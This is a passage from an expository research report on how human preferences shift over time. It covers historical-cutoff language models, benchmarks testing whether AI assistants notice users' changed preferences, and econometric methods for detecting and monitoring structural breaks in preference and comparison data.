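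Researchers could use these models to test value forecasts fairly, by asking a model with a 1913 cutoff how opinion on some question would change and comparing its answer with what happened. Alcohol would be a good subject. The American movement against it was growing in 1913, and the country banned alcohol in 1920 but legalised it again in 1933. A model that simply extended the trend would predict the ban but not its repeal.

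It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can identify who was the American president in 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff. Scanned books contain later additions such as library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by modern editors. TypewriterLM's developers filtered out as much of this as they could, but say that removing all of it remains challenging.

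Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to hold a conversation, since they often use a modern AI system to write or judge the answers. This could especially damage a test of moral forecasts, because modern AI systems tend to give modern moral judgements. TypewriterLM's developers restricted the training answers to words that appeared in a source text from before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

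To check the result, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed much less over time. This is evidence against leaked knowledge of later events, but leaked attitudes would be harder to detect. For example, a model could have absorbed modern views on women's work without being able to name any event after 1913.

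The choice of questions can also reintroduce hindsight. Researchers today know which causes succeeded, and might ask about votes for women but not about the many campaigns that failed. They would need to choose questions that people were arguing about at the time. Numerical answers are also scarce, because regular national opinion polls only began in the 1930s.

The historical models are also not very capable. On easy science questions, most with four answer choices, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. If one of them failed to predict a change in values, it would be hard to tell whether the change was unpredictable or the model was too weak.

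The published experiments with these models were not designed to test whether a model can predict the future. Luo and colleagues tested general ability and knowledge of events. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or a modern model and guess how it would judge various moral situations. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral.

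More useful models for polls may already exist. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts without hindsight. One with a 2010 cutoff could be used to repeat Ghenis's 14-year test. These models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, but polls are available for the whole period.

### When a trend is worth extending

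GPT-4o and Charlesworth's statistical model both failed by extending a trend that then reversed. As with the location shifts described earlier, a close fit to past data did not prevent the error. But both failures involve the same country, the same few years and largely the same subject, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Extending a trend is risky even when the trend is real. If opinion has been moving by 2 points a year, a developer who extends the trend three years ahead will forecast a 6-point shift, and that forecast will be wrong if the pace or direction changes.

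| What happens next | Error from repeating today's figure | Error from extending the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 6 | 0 |
| The trend stops | 0 | 6 |
| The trend reverses at the same speed | 6 | 12 |

Extending the trend gives smaller errors on average than assuming no change only if the trend is more likely than not to continue. If the developer uses the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight, the chance that the trend continues must exceed the chance that it stops plus three times the chance that it reverses.

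Nobody has a good estimate of these chances. Ghenis lists results for six GSS questions in 2018, 2021 and 2024. Opinion moved in the same direction in both periods on only two of them. Some of the reversals are probably noise or effects of the 2021 web survey, and a trend that has lasted for decades should be more likely to continue than a three-year change. But acceptance of same-sex relations had been rising for three decades when GPT-4o extrapolated the trend.

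## Do AI models notice when a person's preferences have changed?

Most of the evidence so far is about whole populations. Researchers can study individuals by asking them the same questions every few days, or by simulating a person, in which case they know exactly what changed and when. Such tests are useful in practice because some AI assistants now store months of conversation with each user, including preferences the user no longer has.

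### A simulated person with a known break

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users, each with six months of conversations with an AI assistant. Every user has a hidden list of preferences that change only when a life event occurs, and one event can change several at once. The researchers therefore know the date and cause of every structural break.

One simulated user, a restaurant owner, likes the assistant to comfort her with stories after a breakup in September. In November she decides to run for city council, and from then on she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model under test reads her whole history (a typical user's is about as long as a 400-page book) and picks the best of five replies. The right reply is a short plan, and one of the wrong ones is a story, which would have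 suited her in September.

When users mention a life event, they don't say which preferences it changed, so the model has to infer this. Some users also show the new preference in later conversations.

The test has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about a preference that changed and the rest about one that didn't. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five AI models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removes questions whose wording gives away the answer, but it also means a model can score below 20%, the rate for random guessing.

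Of the 25 models in the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below 20%. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, it would choose the outdated preference in 25% of its errors. All 25 models chose it more often, in 29.2% of their errors on average.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all of the excess comes from questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three language models that wrote the conversations. The outdated preference made up 38.2% of errors on those questions, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets. The 25 models also did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed, getting 27.9% right compared with 25.1% for changed ones. They seem to struggle mostly with finding and applying any preference in a long history.

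### Adding one sentence

A smaller experiment isolates the change better. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They first cut the history down to the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

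| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history to a small fraction of its length didn't help, but the added sentence raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. They could often use a change when told about it, but had trouble inferring it from the event.

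With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered with the outdated preference in 76 of its 146 errors, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 47 of its 84. Both shares are over half, far above 25%. This is partly because the shortened history contains little about preferences other than the old and new ones.

People can usually infer someone's new preference from the old one and a conversation about the event that changed it. Three annotators read both and chose among five possible new preferences, and a majority picked the intended one on 52 of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three picked it, Gemini 4 Argon got 76% right when given the full history, and GPT-6 Astra got 33%. The sample is small, but it suggests that at least one recent model notices most changes that are obvious to people.

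Some of the remaining errors may be due to the replies themselves. When the two models saw one reply at a time and had to name the preference it reflected, they gave the intended answer only 82% of the time.

Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages instead of reading all of it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42% when it used a keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event that changed the preference for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Someone who talks about a diagnosis or a new job usually doesn't mention the preference it will change, so a search for that preference misses the conversation. A developer who looks for breaks only in data about preferences could miss their causes for the same reason.

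The newest models in the full test are Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. The test leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which all appear in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% on its 200 questions, well above Claude Opus 4.5's 51.3% on all the changed preferences, so the full test probably understates what current models can do.

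### Noticing a change and acting on it

A model can recognize that a user's situation has changed when asked directly, but still answer other questions as if it hadn't. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. In the easier scenarios, where both remarks concern the same thing, such as where the user lives, it got 92% right when asked directly whether the old information still held, 71% when it had to give advice that depended on the change, and 30% when the question assumed the old information was still true.

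A broken leg is a change in circumstances. The user may love cycling as much as ever, so an assistant should stop suggesting it for now but keep "likes cycling" in its records.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave an assistant a record of how each preference had changed and asked it to write replies for 120 cases from HorizonBench. The replies fitted the current preference 31% of the time and the old one 29% of the time. When a second step checked each draft against the record and rewrote it if necessary, 46% fitted the current preference. A simpler check reached 42%, so most of the improvement did not depend on using the more complex one.

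Some of this failure is unrelated to change. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) finds that even the best systems turn no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remember into suitable behaviour. But outdated preferences seem to be a large part of the problem in recommendations. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes another test with simulated users and attributes 64% of the recommendation errors in a small manual check to preferences the user had dropped. Spot checks of Claude Fable 5 and three other newer models gave recommendation scores in a similar range, though with only one simulated user.

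### How often do real people change?

To make their simulated users change at a realistic rate, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new event they expected in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same preferences again. The researchers analysed 470 events that had happened or were under way. In 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points.

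The figure depends heavily on the 3-point threshold. It is 70% with a threshold of 1 point, 46% with 2 points, and 7% with 4 points.

The 17.5% also includes any large change between two surveys, whatever the cause. Someone who gives a rating of 2 one fortnight and 5 the next may have been in a bad mood the first time. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences in every survey, so other researchers could use those ratings to check how often people's answers change that much when nothing relevant has happened. Participants also kept rating the event-related preferences in later surveys, so researchers could check which changes lasted, as a structural break would.

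The study covered only events that people had expected, not shocks such as a sudden job loss. All but one of the 160 participants were under 40, as far as the published figures show, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training. That makes them a poor sample of the public, but they may be fairly similar to the people whose judgements are used to train reward models.

### Unstable answers and unstable rules

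In the kidney study described earlier, the 404 participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers when they saw the same pairs of patients again, with no particular event to explain the changes. Keswani and colleagues also distinguish people whose answers are unstable from people whose rule for deciding is unstable.

Suppose Ann uses the same rule in every session, and it scores one patient 5.1 and the other 5.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks the first patient only 52% of the time, so her answer will often change even though her rule hasn't. Ben starts by favouring whoever has waited longest and later switches to whoever has the most children. If the patient who has waited longer also has more children, Ben's answer stays the same although his rule has changed completely.

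To measure the stability of answers, Keswani and colleagues counted how often each person gave their own most common answer to a repeated pair. To measure the stability of rules, they took the models of a person's answers from two different sessions, had both predict choices for 10,000 random pairs and compared the predictions:

$$\text{rule stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

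Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| | More stable rule | Less stable rule |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

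Models that were each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate for all four groups.

The two measures overlap, because erratic answers also make the fitted rule look different each time. Many of the 153 people may therefore be more like Ann than Ben. The best evidence that some of their rules really changed is that a model trained on one of their sessions usually made more errors the more questions the person had answered since then. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. Purely random answers would keep the error rate high without making it rise, but growing boredom could make it rise.

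Boredom may also explain the simpler rules mentioned earlier. People in the two groups with stable answers relied increasingly on the one feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought, or just tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The difference matters to developers because, for example, giving recent answers more weight would help with Ben but throw away useful data about Ann.

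### When a value and a surface feature come apart

A value model can also learn the wrong thing about a person whose values never changed. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could learn that the patient wants explanations or that they want family doctors.

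The researchers tested this by showing a language model up to 40 choices by one user, who always preferred, for example, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicted whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the writing style.

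Across nine models the rate was 0.30, and every model was below 0.5. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, possibly because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

Both explanations fit the examples equally well, so the examples don't show which prediction is right. The same problem arose with the patients on ventilators, where no one could tell from old decisions whether people cared about the heartbeat or the brain. The 0.30 is therefore evidence of which way models lean when the examples are ambiguous, not an error rate. The researchers checked that people could match options to values, but they told those people which value the user held, so the check doesn't show how people would do on the models' task.

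The models are also old, with none newer than GPT-4.1, and they saw the choices in a prompt instead of being trained on them. Training a reward model could have a different effect, although the reward model mentioned earlier, which learned to favour long answers, made a similar mistake.

Outside the laboratory, a technological transition can separate a value from a surface feature that used to accompany it. Before chatbots, a well-written letter of condolence usually meant that somebody had spent time on it. People who preferred such letters may have liked the writing or the effort, and a value model fitted to their choices couldn't have distinguished the two. Now anyone can use a chatbot to produce a well-written letter in seconds. A value model that had learned to reward good writing would score the chatbot's letter above a clumsy one that a friend had struggled over, but someone who had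 always cared about the effort would choose the friend's letter. If the model followed the surface feature 70% of the time, as in this test, it would predict this person's choices less well than a coin toss. As in the ventilator example, its developer might mistake these errors for evidence of a structural break.

### From one person to a society

Individuals' preferences can change a lot without changing the overall preferences of society. If 10 people in every 100 switch from the convenient option to the private one and another 10 switch the other way, the totals stay the same. The 17.5% figure measures how far ratings moved but not in which direction, so we can't tell from it whether the average changed.

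A large change in society can also be almost invisible in individuals. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 61% to 55% between 2022 and 2024, a net change of only 6 people in 100. The kidney participants changed at least 6% of their answers within two weeks for no obvious reason, so an assistant that saw only one user's answers could hardly tell such a shift from ordinary inconsistency. A survey of thousands of people can reveal it because random changes mostly cancel out, leaving the shared shift visible.

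HorizonBench is easier than real life in one respect, because the event that caused the change is always in the history. After a technological transition, there may be no such event to find, particularly if people's priorities change without public debate. The simulated users also don't influence one another, so the test can't reproduce imitation or the kind of backlash that may have reversed the trend in the American polls.

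A developer can compare preferences across many users, which a single user's assistant cannot do. If the preferences of thousands of people with different jobs, ages and recent life events all start to change in the same direction in the same month, the changes probably have a common cause. None of these studies tested whether an AI model could spot such a pattern.

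## How are breaks found in past preference data?

If thousands of people's preferences changed in the same month, the change should be visible in dated records. Economists have developed a series of tests for finding such a change afterwards, each requiring less advance knowledge than the one before.

Suppose a developer asks 100 people a month to choose between a convenient option and a more private one, and does this for 40 months. On average, 38% choose the private option in the first 20 months and 42% in the last 20. With 100 people a month, chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 5 points. The developer has to work out whether preferences changed or the difference is due to chance.

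### When the date is known

Imagine that a large company leaked its customers' messages at the end of month 20, and that the developer chose this date before looking at the data. The economist Gregory Chow's test compares two fits. One uses a single average of 40% for all 40 months, and the other uses 38% before the leak and 42% after it. The developer adds up the squared errors of each fit and calculates

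$$F = \frac{(SSE - SSE_{\text{split}})/k}{SSE_{\text{split}}/(n-m)}$$

Here $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors for the single fit, $SSE_{\text{split}}$ is the sum for the two separate fits, $k$ is the number of parameters that may change (one average), $m$ is the number of parameters in the split fit (two averages), and $n$ is the number of months. If the sums are 1,110 and 950, then $F$ is 160 divided by 25, or 6.4. When preferences are stable, $F$ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so 6.4 is fairly good evidence of a change.

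A 4-point difference between the two halves isn't good evidence of an abrupt change, because the halves would differ by the same amount if the share had climbed steadily by 0.2 points a month, and $F$ would be about 6. To tell a break from drift, the developer has to include a trend in both fits and see whether the split still helps.

### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of a break. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt suggested calculating the test statistic at every possible date and taking the largest value. But the largest of many values tends to be large even when nothing has changed. Picking the date by looking at a graph causes the same problem, because people pick the biggest jump.

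Quandt's idea was hard to use until the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large the maximum has to be. For one parameter, the ordinary 5% cut-off of 3.84 applies only to a date chosen in advance. The cut-offs for a search are much higher, according to his corrected figures in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*:

| Dates considered | $F$ must exceed |
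|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 |
| Every date in the middle 70% of the data | 8.68 |
| Every date in the middle 90% of the data | 9.71 |

An $F$ of 6.4 is therefore significant if the developer named the date in advance, but not if the developer found it by searching.

The cut-offs also rise with the number of parameters, and Andrews's table stops at 20, while a reward network can have billions. A developer would probably have to test a few summary quantities instead, such as the weight people put on privacy.

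A test statistic above the standard cut-off may not be enough to establish a break. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested for breaks in a seven-parameter model for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% cut-off of 26.72. Hansen then generated artificial data with the same predictors and no break, and found statistics at least as large about 11% of the time, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

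The search for breaks finds too many in small samples. The standard cut-offs also assume that the distribution of the predictors is stable. This would often be false for preference data, because developers keep changing which answers they ask people to compare. A test could then indicate a break because the questions changed, even if preferences stayed the same.

Dating a break is harder than detecting one. Researchers usually estimate the date by choosing the split in the data that gives the smallest total squared error. Hansen found strong evidence that American growth became steadier in the early 1980s, but two methods gave very different 90% intervals for the date of the change. One covered three quarters of 1983, while the other ran from late 1980 to late 1993, a period that includes the arrival of the IBM PC, the handheld mobile phone and the World Wide Web. If the wider interval is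 right, the date helps little in choosing between these as causes.

Adding more years of data does little to help date a break, because only observations near the break carry much information about when it happened. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) says that larger breaks are easier to date. Surveying more people each month should also help, since it reduces the noise.

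### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss a change that later reverses. If approval falls for a year and then recovers, no single date separates a high period from a low one. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks, which selects the set of dates that minimises the total squared error.

There are 575,757 ways to place five breaks in 40 months, but only 820 possible segments, since a segment is just a starting month and an ending month. A technique called dynamic programming calculates the error for each segment once, then finds the best division of progressively longer periods. For example, if the best division of the first 30 months ends with a segment covering months 23 to 30, the first 22 months must also be divided in the best way. The computer has already found that division and can reuse it.

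Adding a break never makes the fit worse, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of one or more, up to about five. If there seems to be at least one, the researcher can then test whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. They warn against applying this second step mechanically, because it sometimes stops too early.

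Researchers can also test several series together for a break at the same date, which can make the estimates much more precise. A developer could do this with series for different age groups or countries.

### A possible shift at every date

Hendry and several colleagues took a different approach, called indicator saturation. In *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation*, Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015) describe a version for location shifts. For each month, they create a variable that equals 1 up to that month and 0 afterwards. Including one of these variables in a regression lets the average shift after that month.

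A step for each of the 40 months gives too many variables to test at once. The simplest solution is to run one regression with the first half of the steps and another with the second half, noting which steps are statistically significant in each. The researcher then puts the significant steps from both halves into one regression and keeps those that are still significant. In practice, software tries many different blocks of steps.

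Testing so many steps will produce some false ones. If the significance level is one divided by the number of observations, about one false step should remain on average. In simulations with 100 observations, no shifts and a 1% level, 1.3% of the steps remained, or slightly more than one step.

A step in June and a step in July differ in only one month, so the data can seldom show which is right. In *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026) prove that their version of the method can reliably find a window containing the break, but not its exact date. Their version gives each possible step a probability. When the probability is spread over several neighbouring dates, the change may have been gradual.

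They searched for sudden falls in emissions from European road transport, then for climate policies that could explain them. A researcher could search for the effects of technology on values in the same way, but could easily find false matches. Climate policies usually have a starting date, while technologies spread over years, so some technology would be spreading around almost any break. The result would be more convincing if the researcher named the technology and a range of dates before searching.

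### Breaks near the end of the data

Developers care most about recent breaks, which are the hardest to find. Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the data out of a search for break dates, because estimates from very short segments are misleading. In a survey series that runs from 1973 to 2024, a standard search therefore cannot find a break after about 2016. It would miss the recent fall in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations.

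Indicator saturation has no minimum segment length, so it can consider recent dates. It still has few observations to work with. If the researcher knows the date of a shift of size $\lambda$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the test statistic will on average be about

$$\psi = \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{T_1\,(T-T_1)}{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $T_1$ is the number before the shift. For 100 observations and a shift as large as the noise, this gives:

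| Observations after the shift | Average test statistic | Chance of detection at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 66% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6% |

Andrews also developed a test for breaks near the end of a sample. It compares how badly the model fits the last few observations with how badly it fits each earlier stretch of the same length. If fewer than 5% of the earlier stretches fit as badly, the model has probably stopped working. Hansen applied the test to the last three years of the GDP data and found little sign of a break.

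Surveys have a large number of respondents but few dates. Acceptance of same-sex relations was 62% in the 2021 General Social Survey and 55% in 2024. Suppose 1,500 people answered the question each time. The difference divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{0.62-0.55}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.62\times0.38}{1500}+\dfrac{0.55\times0.45}{1500}}} \approx 3.9$$

A difference this large would almost never occur by chance if opinion were the same in both years and the survey were a simple random sample. But national surveys often interview people in clusters and weight some respondents more than others. If this doubles the variance, $z$ falls to 2.8. Opinion may also fluctuate a little from survey to survey, for instance because of the news. If this typically moves each result by 2 points, $z$ falls to 1.8, below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

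Even a much larger $z$ wouldn't show that the change will last. A variable for a one-off dip in 2024 and a variable for a permanent shift starting in 2024 both equal 0 in every earlier survey and 1 in 2024, so no test on these data can tell them apart, however many people the survey interviews. The next survey can, because the dip variable returns to 0 while the shift variable stays at 1. This is why Gallup's four low results in a row are better evidence of a lasting change than the General Social Survey's single low result, although they can't rule out a later recovery.

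### Tests made for comparisons

The tests described so far need a series of numbers, such as a monthly percentage. They work if people keep comparing the same two options. But with 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most will come up too rarely to give a useful monthly figure.

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, solve this by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each segment of the data. They choose the division into segments that minimises

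$$\sum_{\text{segments}} L(\text{segment}) + \gamma \times \text{number of segments}$$

$L$ is the lowest total loss that any set of scores can achieve on the comparisons in that segment, using the loss developers use to train reward models. The penalty $\gamma$ stops the method from adding a segment for every small fluctuation. The researchers choose $\gamma$ by looking for breaks using only every second comparison and checking how well the resulting models predict the comparisons they left out. As in Bai and Perron's method, dynamic programming finds the best division into segments.

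They prove that the method finds the right number of breaks, with high probability, if

$$\Delta\,\kappa^2 \ge C\,n^2\log(Tn)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of comparisons in the shortest segment, $n$ is the number of options and $T$ is the total number of comparisons. The size of the jump, $\kappa^2$, is the sum of the squared changes in all the options' scores. $C$ combines several other factors and is larger when there are more breaks or when some options almost always lose.

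Suppose a break raises one option's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1, so that $\kappa^2$ is 2. Going from 10 options to 100 raises $n^2$ from 100 to 10,000 but leaves $\kappa^2$ at 2, so the condition requires at least 100 times as many comparisons in each segment. If 1,000 comparisons were enough for 10 options, 100 options would need more than 100,000.

The number of comparisons needed grows more slowly with the number of options if the break affects every option. If every score moves by 1, half of them up and half down, increasing the number of options from 10 to 100 also increases $\kappa^2$ from 10 to 100. The developer then needs only about 10 times as many comparisons, or roughly the same number per option. A general change in priorities should therefore be much easier to find than a technology's effect on a few options among many.

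A developer can't calculate the required sample size from the condition, because its constants are unknown. The condition may also overstate how much data is needed. In simulations with 100 options and only 1,000 comparisons per segment, the method found the right number of breaks in all 100 trials, and the estimated dates were off by about 13 comparisons. But the simulated breaks were very large, reversing the order of all the options or of those within each half.

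Li, Wang and Rinaldo applied their method to basketball results, treating each game as a comparison between two of 24 American professional teams. They found seven breaks between 1980 and 2016. One came in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired from the Chicago Bulls. The Bulls' score fell from the highest to the lowest, and their estimated chance of beating the San Antonio Spurs fell from 62% to 11%. This suggests the method can find real breaks, although it is easy to find a memorable event near almost any date in basketball history.

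Several researchers have since extended the approach. Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, for example, also sort the options into groups. The extension closest to a reward model is Han and Lee (2024), *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, which describes each option by its features:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_i + z_i \cdot \beta$$

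The list $z_i$ contains the option's features, $\beta$ contains their weights, and $\alpha_i$ is whatever the features don't explain. For the basketball teams, the features were average salary, three-point shooting and rebounds. Han and Lee found nine breaks in the same data, including one around Jordan's first retirement.

Their method also did better in simulations. With 20 options and 400 comparisons per segment, it found the right number of breaks in every trial, while the earlier method did so in 80%. These simulations didn't use any features, so the improvement probably came from Han and Lee's different rule for choosing the number of breaks. Features that stay the same over time can't improve the fit within a segment, because the plain Bradley-Terry model can produce the same scores by adjusting $\alpha_i$ alone.

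For reward models, it would help to drop $\alpha_i$. Most answers in a training set appear in too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer before and after a break. If the score depends only on the features, the developer only has to estimate a few weights. In the privacy example, the developer would test for a change in a single weight, $w$. However, if the features leave out something important, such as price, the weights can appear to break when tastes haven't changed. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether comparison data fit a Bradley-Terry model.

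### Which dated records exist

Long-running surveys are the longest dated records of opinion, but they cover few dates and don't include comparisons of AI systems' answers. The repeated survey by Li and colleagues, who created HorizonBench, is closer to what an assistant needs to know, and it also records people's forecasts of their later ratings. But its seven dates are too few for most of these tests. Konrad and colleagues' method may be more suitable, since it works on fairly short series and allows the time of change to differ between people.

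Records from recommendation systems are much more detailed, but they contain regular patterns that a test could wrongly flag as breaks. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) examines KuaiRec, a dataset of people's responses to recommended videos. Randomly chosen videos did better on Sundays than on Mondays. A developer who compared a weekend with the following Monday might conclude that people had lost interest in the videos, so the model needs to include the day of the week.

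The closest match to reward-model data comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses its dated votes up to August 2024 and finds that voters' standards rose. Voters may have wanted better answers or just read the answers more carefully, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two. The models on Arena also improved at an almost steady rate, so the effect of seeing better models is hard to separate from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

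If people become harsher about every answer by the same amount, the gaps between scores stay the same, so a Bradley-Terry model could miss the change completely.

No one seems to have published a search for breaks at unknown dates in Arena's votes, or in the comparisons that companies use to train reward models. The Arena study tested whether changes to the website affected the votes, which is closer to Chow's test because it starts from known dates. Even those dates are uncertain, because they mark when developers changed the code, and voters may have seen the new version later.

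## How soon can a break be noticed while it is happening?

The tests described so far look for breaks in a finished record. To notice a break as it happens, a developer has to test again whenever new comparisons arrive, but repeating a test designed for one use gives too many false alarms.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

If preferences haven't changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If a developer runs it on all the data so far after each of a series of equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 batches and about 37% after 100.

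Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that the chance of a false alarm eventually reaches 100% if a developer keeps repeating a standard test as new data arrive. Suppose the developer adds up a model's errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ errors, chance alone typically moves the sum by about $\sqrt{n}$, and a 5% test gives an alarm when the sum passes $1.96\sqrt{n}$. But the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sum's largest swings grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so the sum will eventually cross any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ even if nothing has changed.

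Chu and his co-authors therefore use a boundary that widens faster. If the developer fitted the model to $T$ past observations, and $t$ counts all observations so far, the alarm sounds when the sum of the errors since monitoring began exceeds

$$\sigma\sqrt{t\left(\ln\frac{t}{T} - 2\ln\alpha\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one error and $\alpha$ is the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm. With 200 past observations, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the limits are:

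| New observations | Limit for a single test | Widening boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 52 |
| 1,800 | 83 | 129 |
| 19,800 | 276 | 460 |

The wider boundary makes the test slower. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in the mean. The test took an average of 70 observations to detect a shift that came 100 observations into monitoring, and 137 to detect one that came 1,000 observations in. Errors from before the break average zero, so they add noise to the sum but no information about the break.

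Otto and Breitung instead add up the errors backwards from the latest one, trying every possible starting point. This cut the delays to 28 and 81 observations. Their test gave false alarms in 3.8% of simulations without a break, compared with 2.2% for the older test, so it may be faster partly because it signals a break more readily.

### A score that can't go below zero

Another way to get rid of old noise is to reset the sum. The statistician E. S. Page proposed this in 1954, in a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. (Economists also use the name for tests like the one by Chu and his co-authors, which don't reset.) After each observation $x_t$, the developer updates a score:

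$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_t)}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability of the observation after the suspected break divided by its probability before. In the privacy example, the share of people who choose the private option rises from 38% to 62%. A private choice is 1.65 times as likely after the break as before it, and the logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5. A convenient choice is less likely by the same factor. The score goes up by 0.5 for each private choice and down by 0.5 for each convenient one, but never falls below zero. If people choose private, convenient, convenient, private, private, the score goes 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.

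Before the break, most choices are convenient and the score keeps falling back to zero. After the break it rises by an average of

$$0.62 \times 0.5 - 0.38 \times 0.5 \approx 0.12$$

per comparison. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new shares. It measures how much evidence of the break each comparison provides, in units called nats.

The developer also has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. If it is the natural logarithm of 1,000,000, or 13.8, false alarms will be at least a million comparisons apart on average. The delay is then roughly

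$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{0.1225} \approx 113 \text{ comparisons}$$

This estimate is slightly cautious. An exact calculation for this score gives an average delay of 108 comparisons, with more than 12 million comparisons between false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 11.5 would cut the delay to 88 comparisons and still leave a million between false alarms.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average interval between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Accepting one every 10,000 comparisons instead of one every million would only reduce the estimate from 113 to 75. Whether the shorter delay is worth the extra false alarms depends on how harmful a late alarm would be. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual tests guard so heavily against false alarms that they often miss real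 failures in small samples. They propose considering the consequences of a missed break when choosing how strict a test should be.

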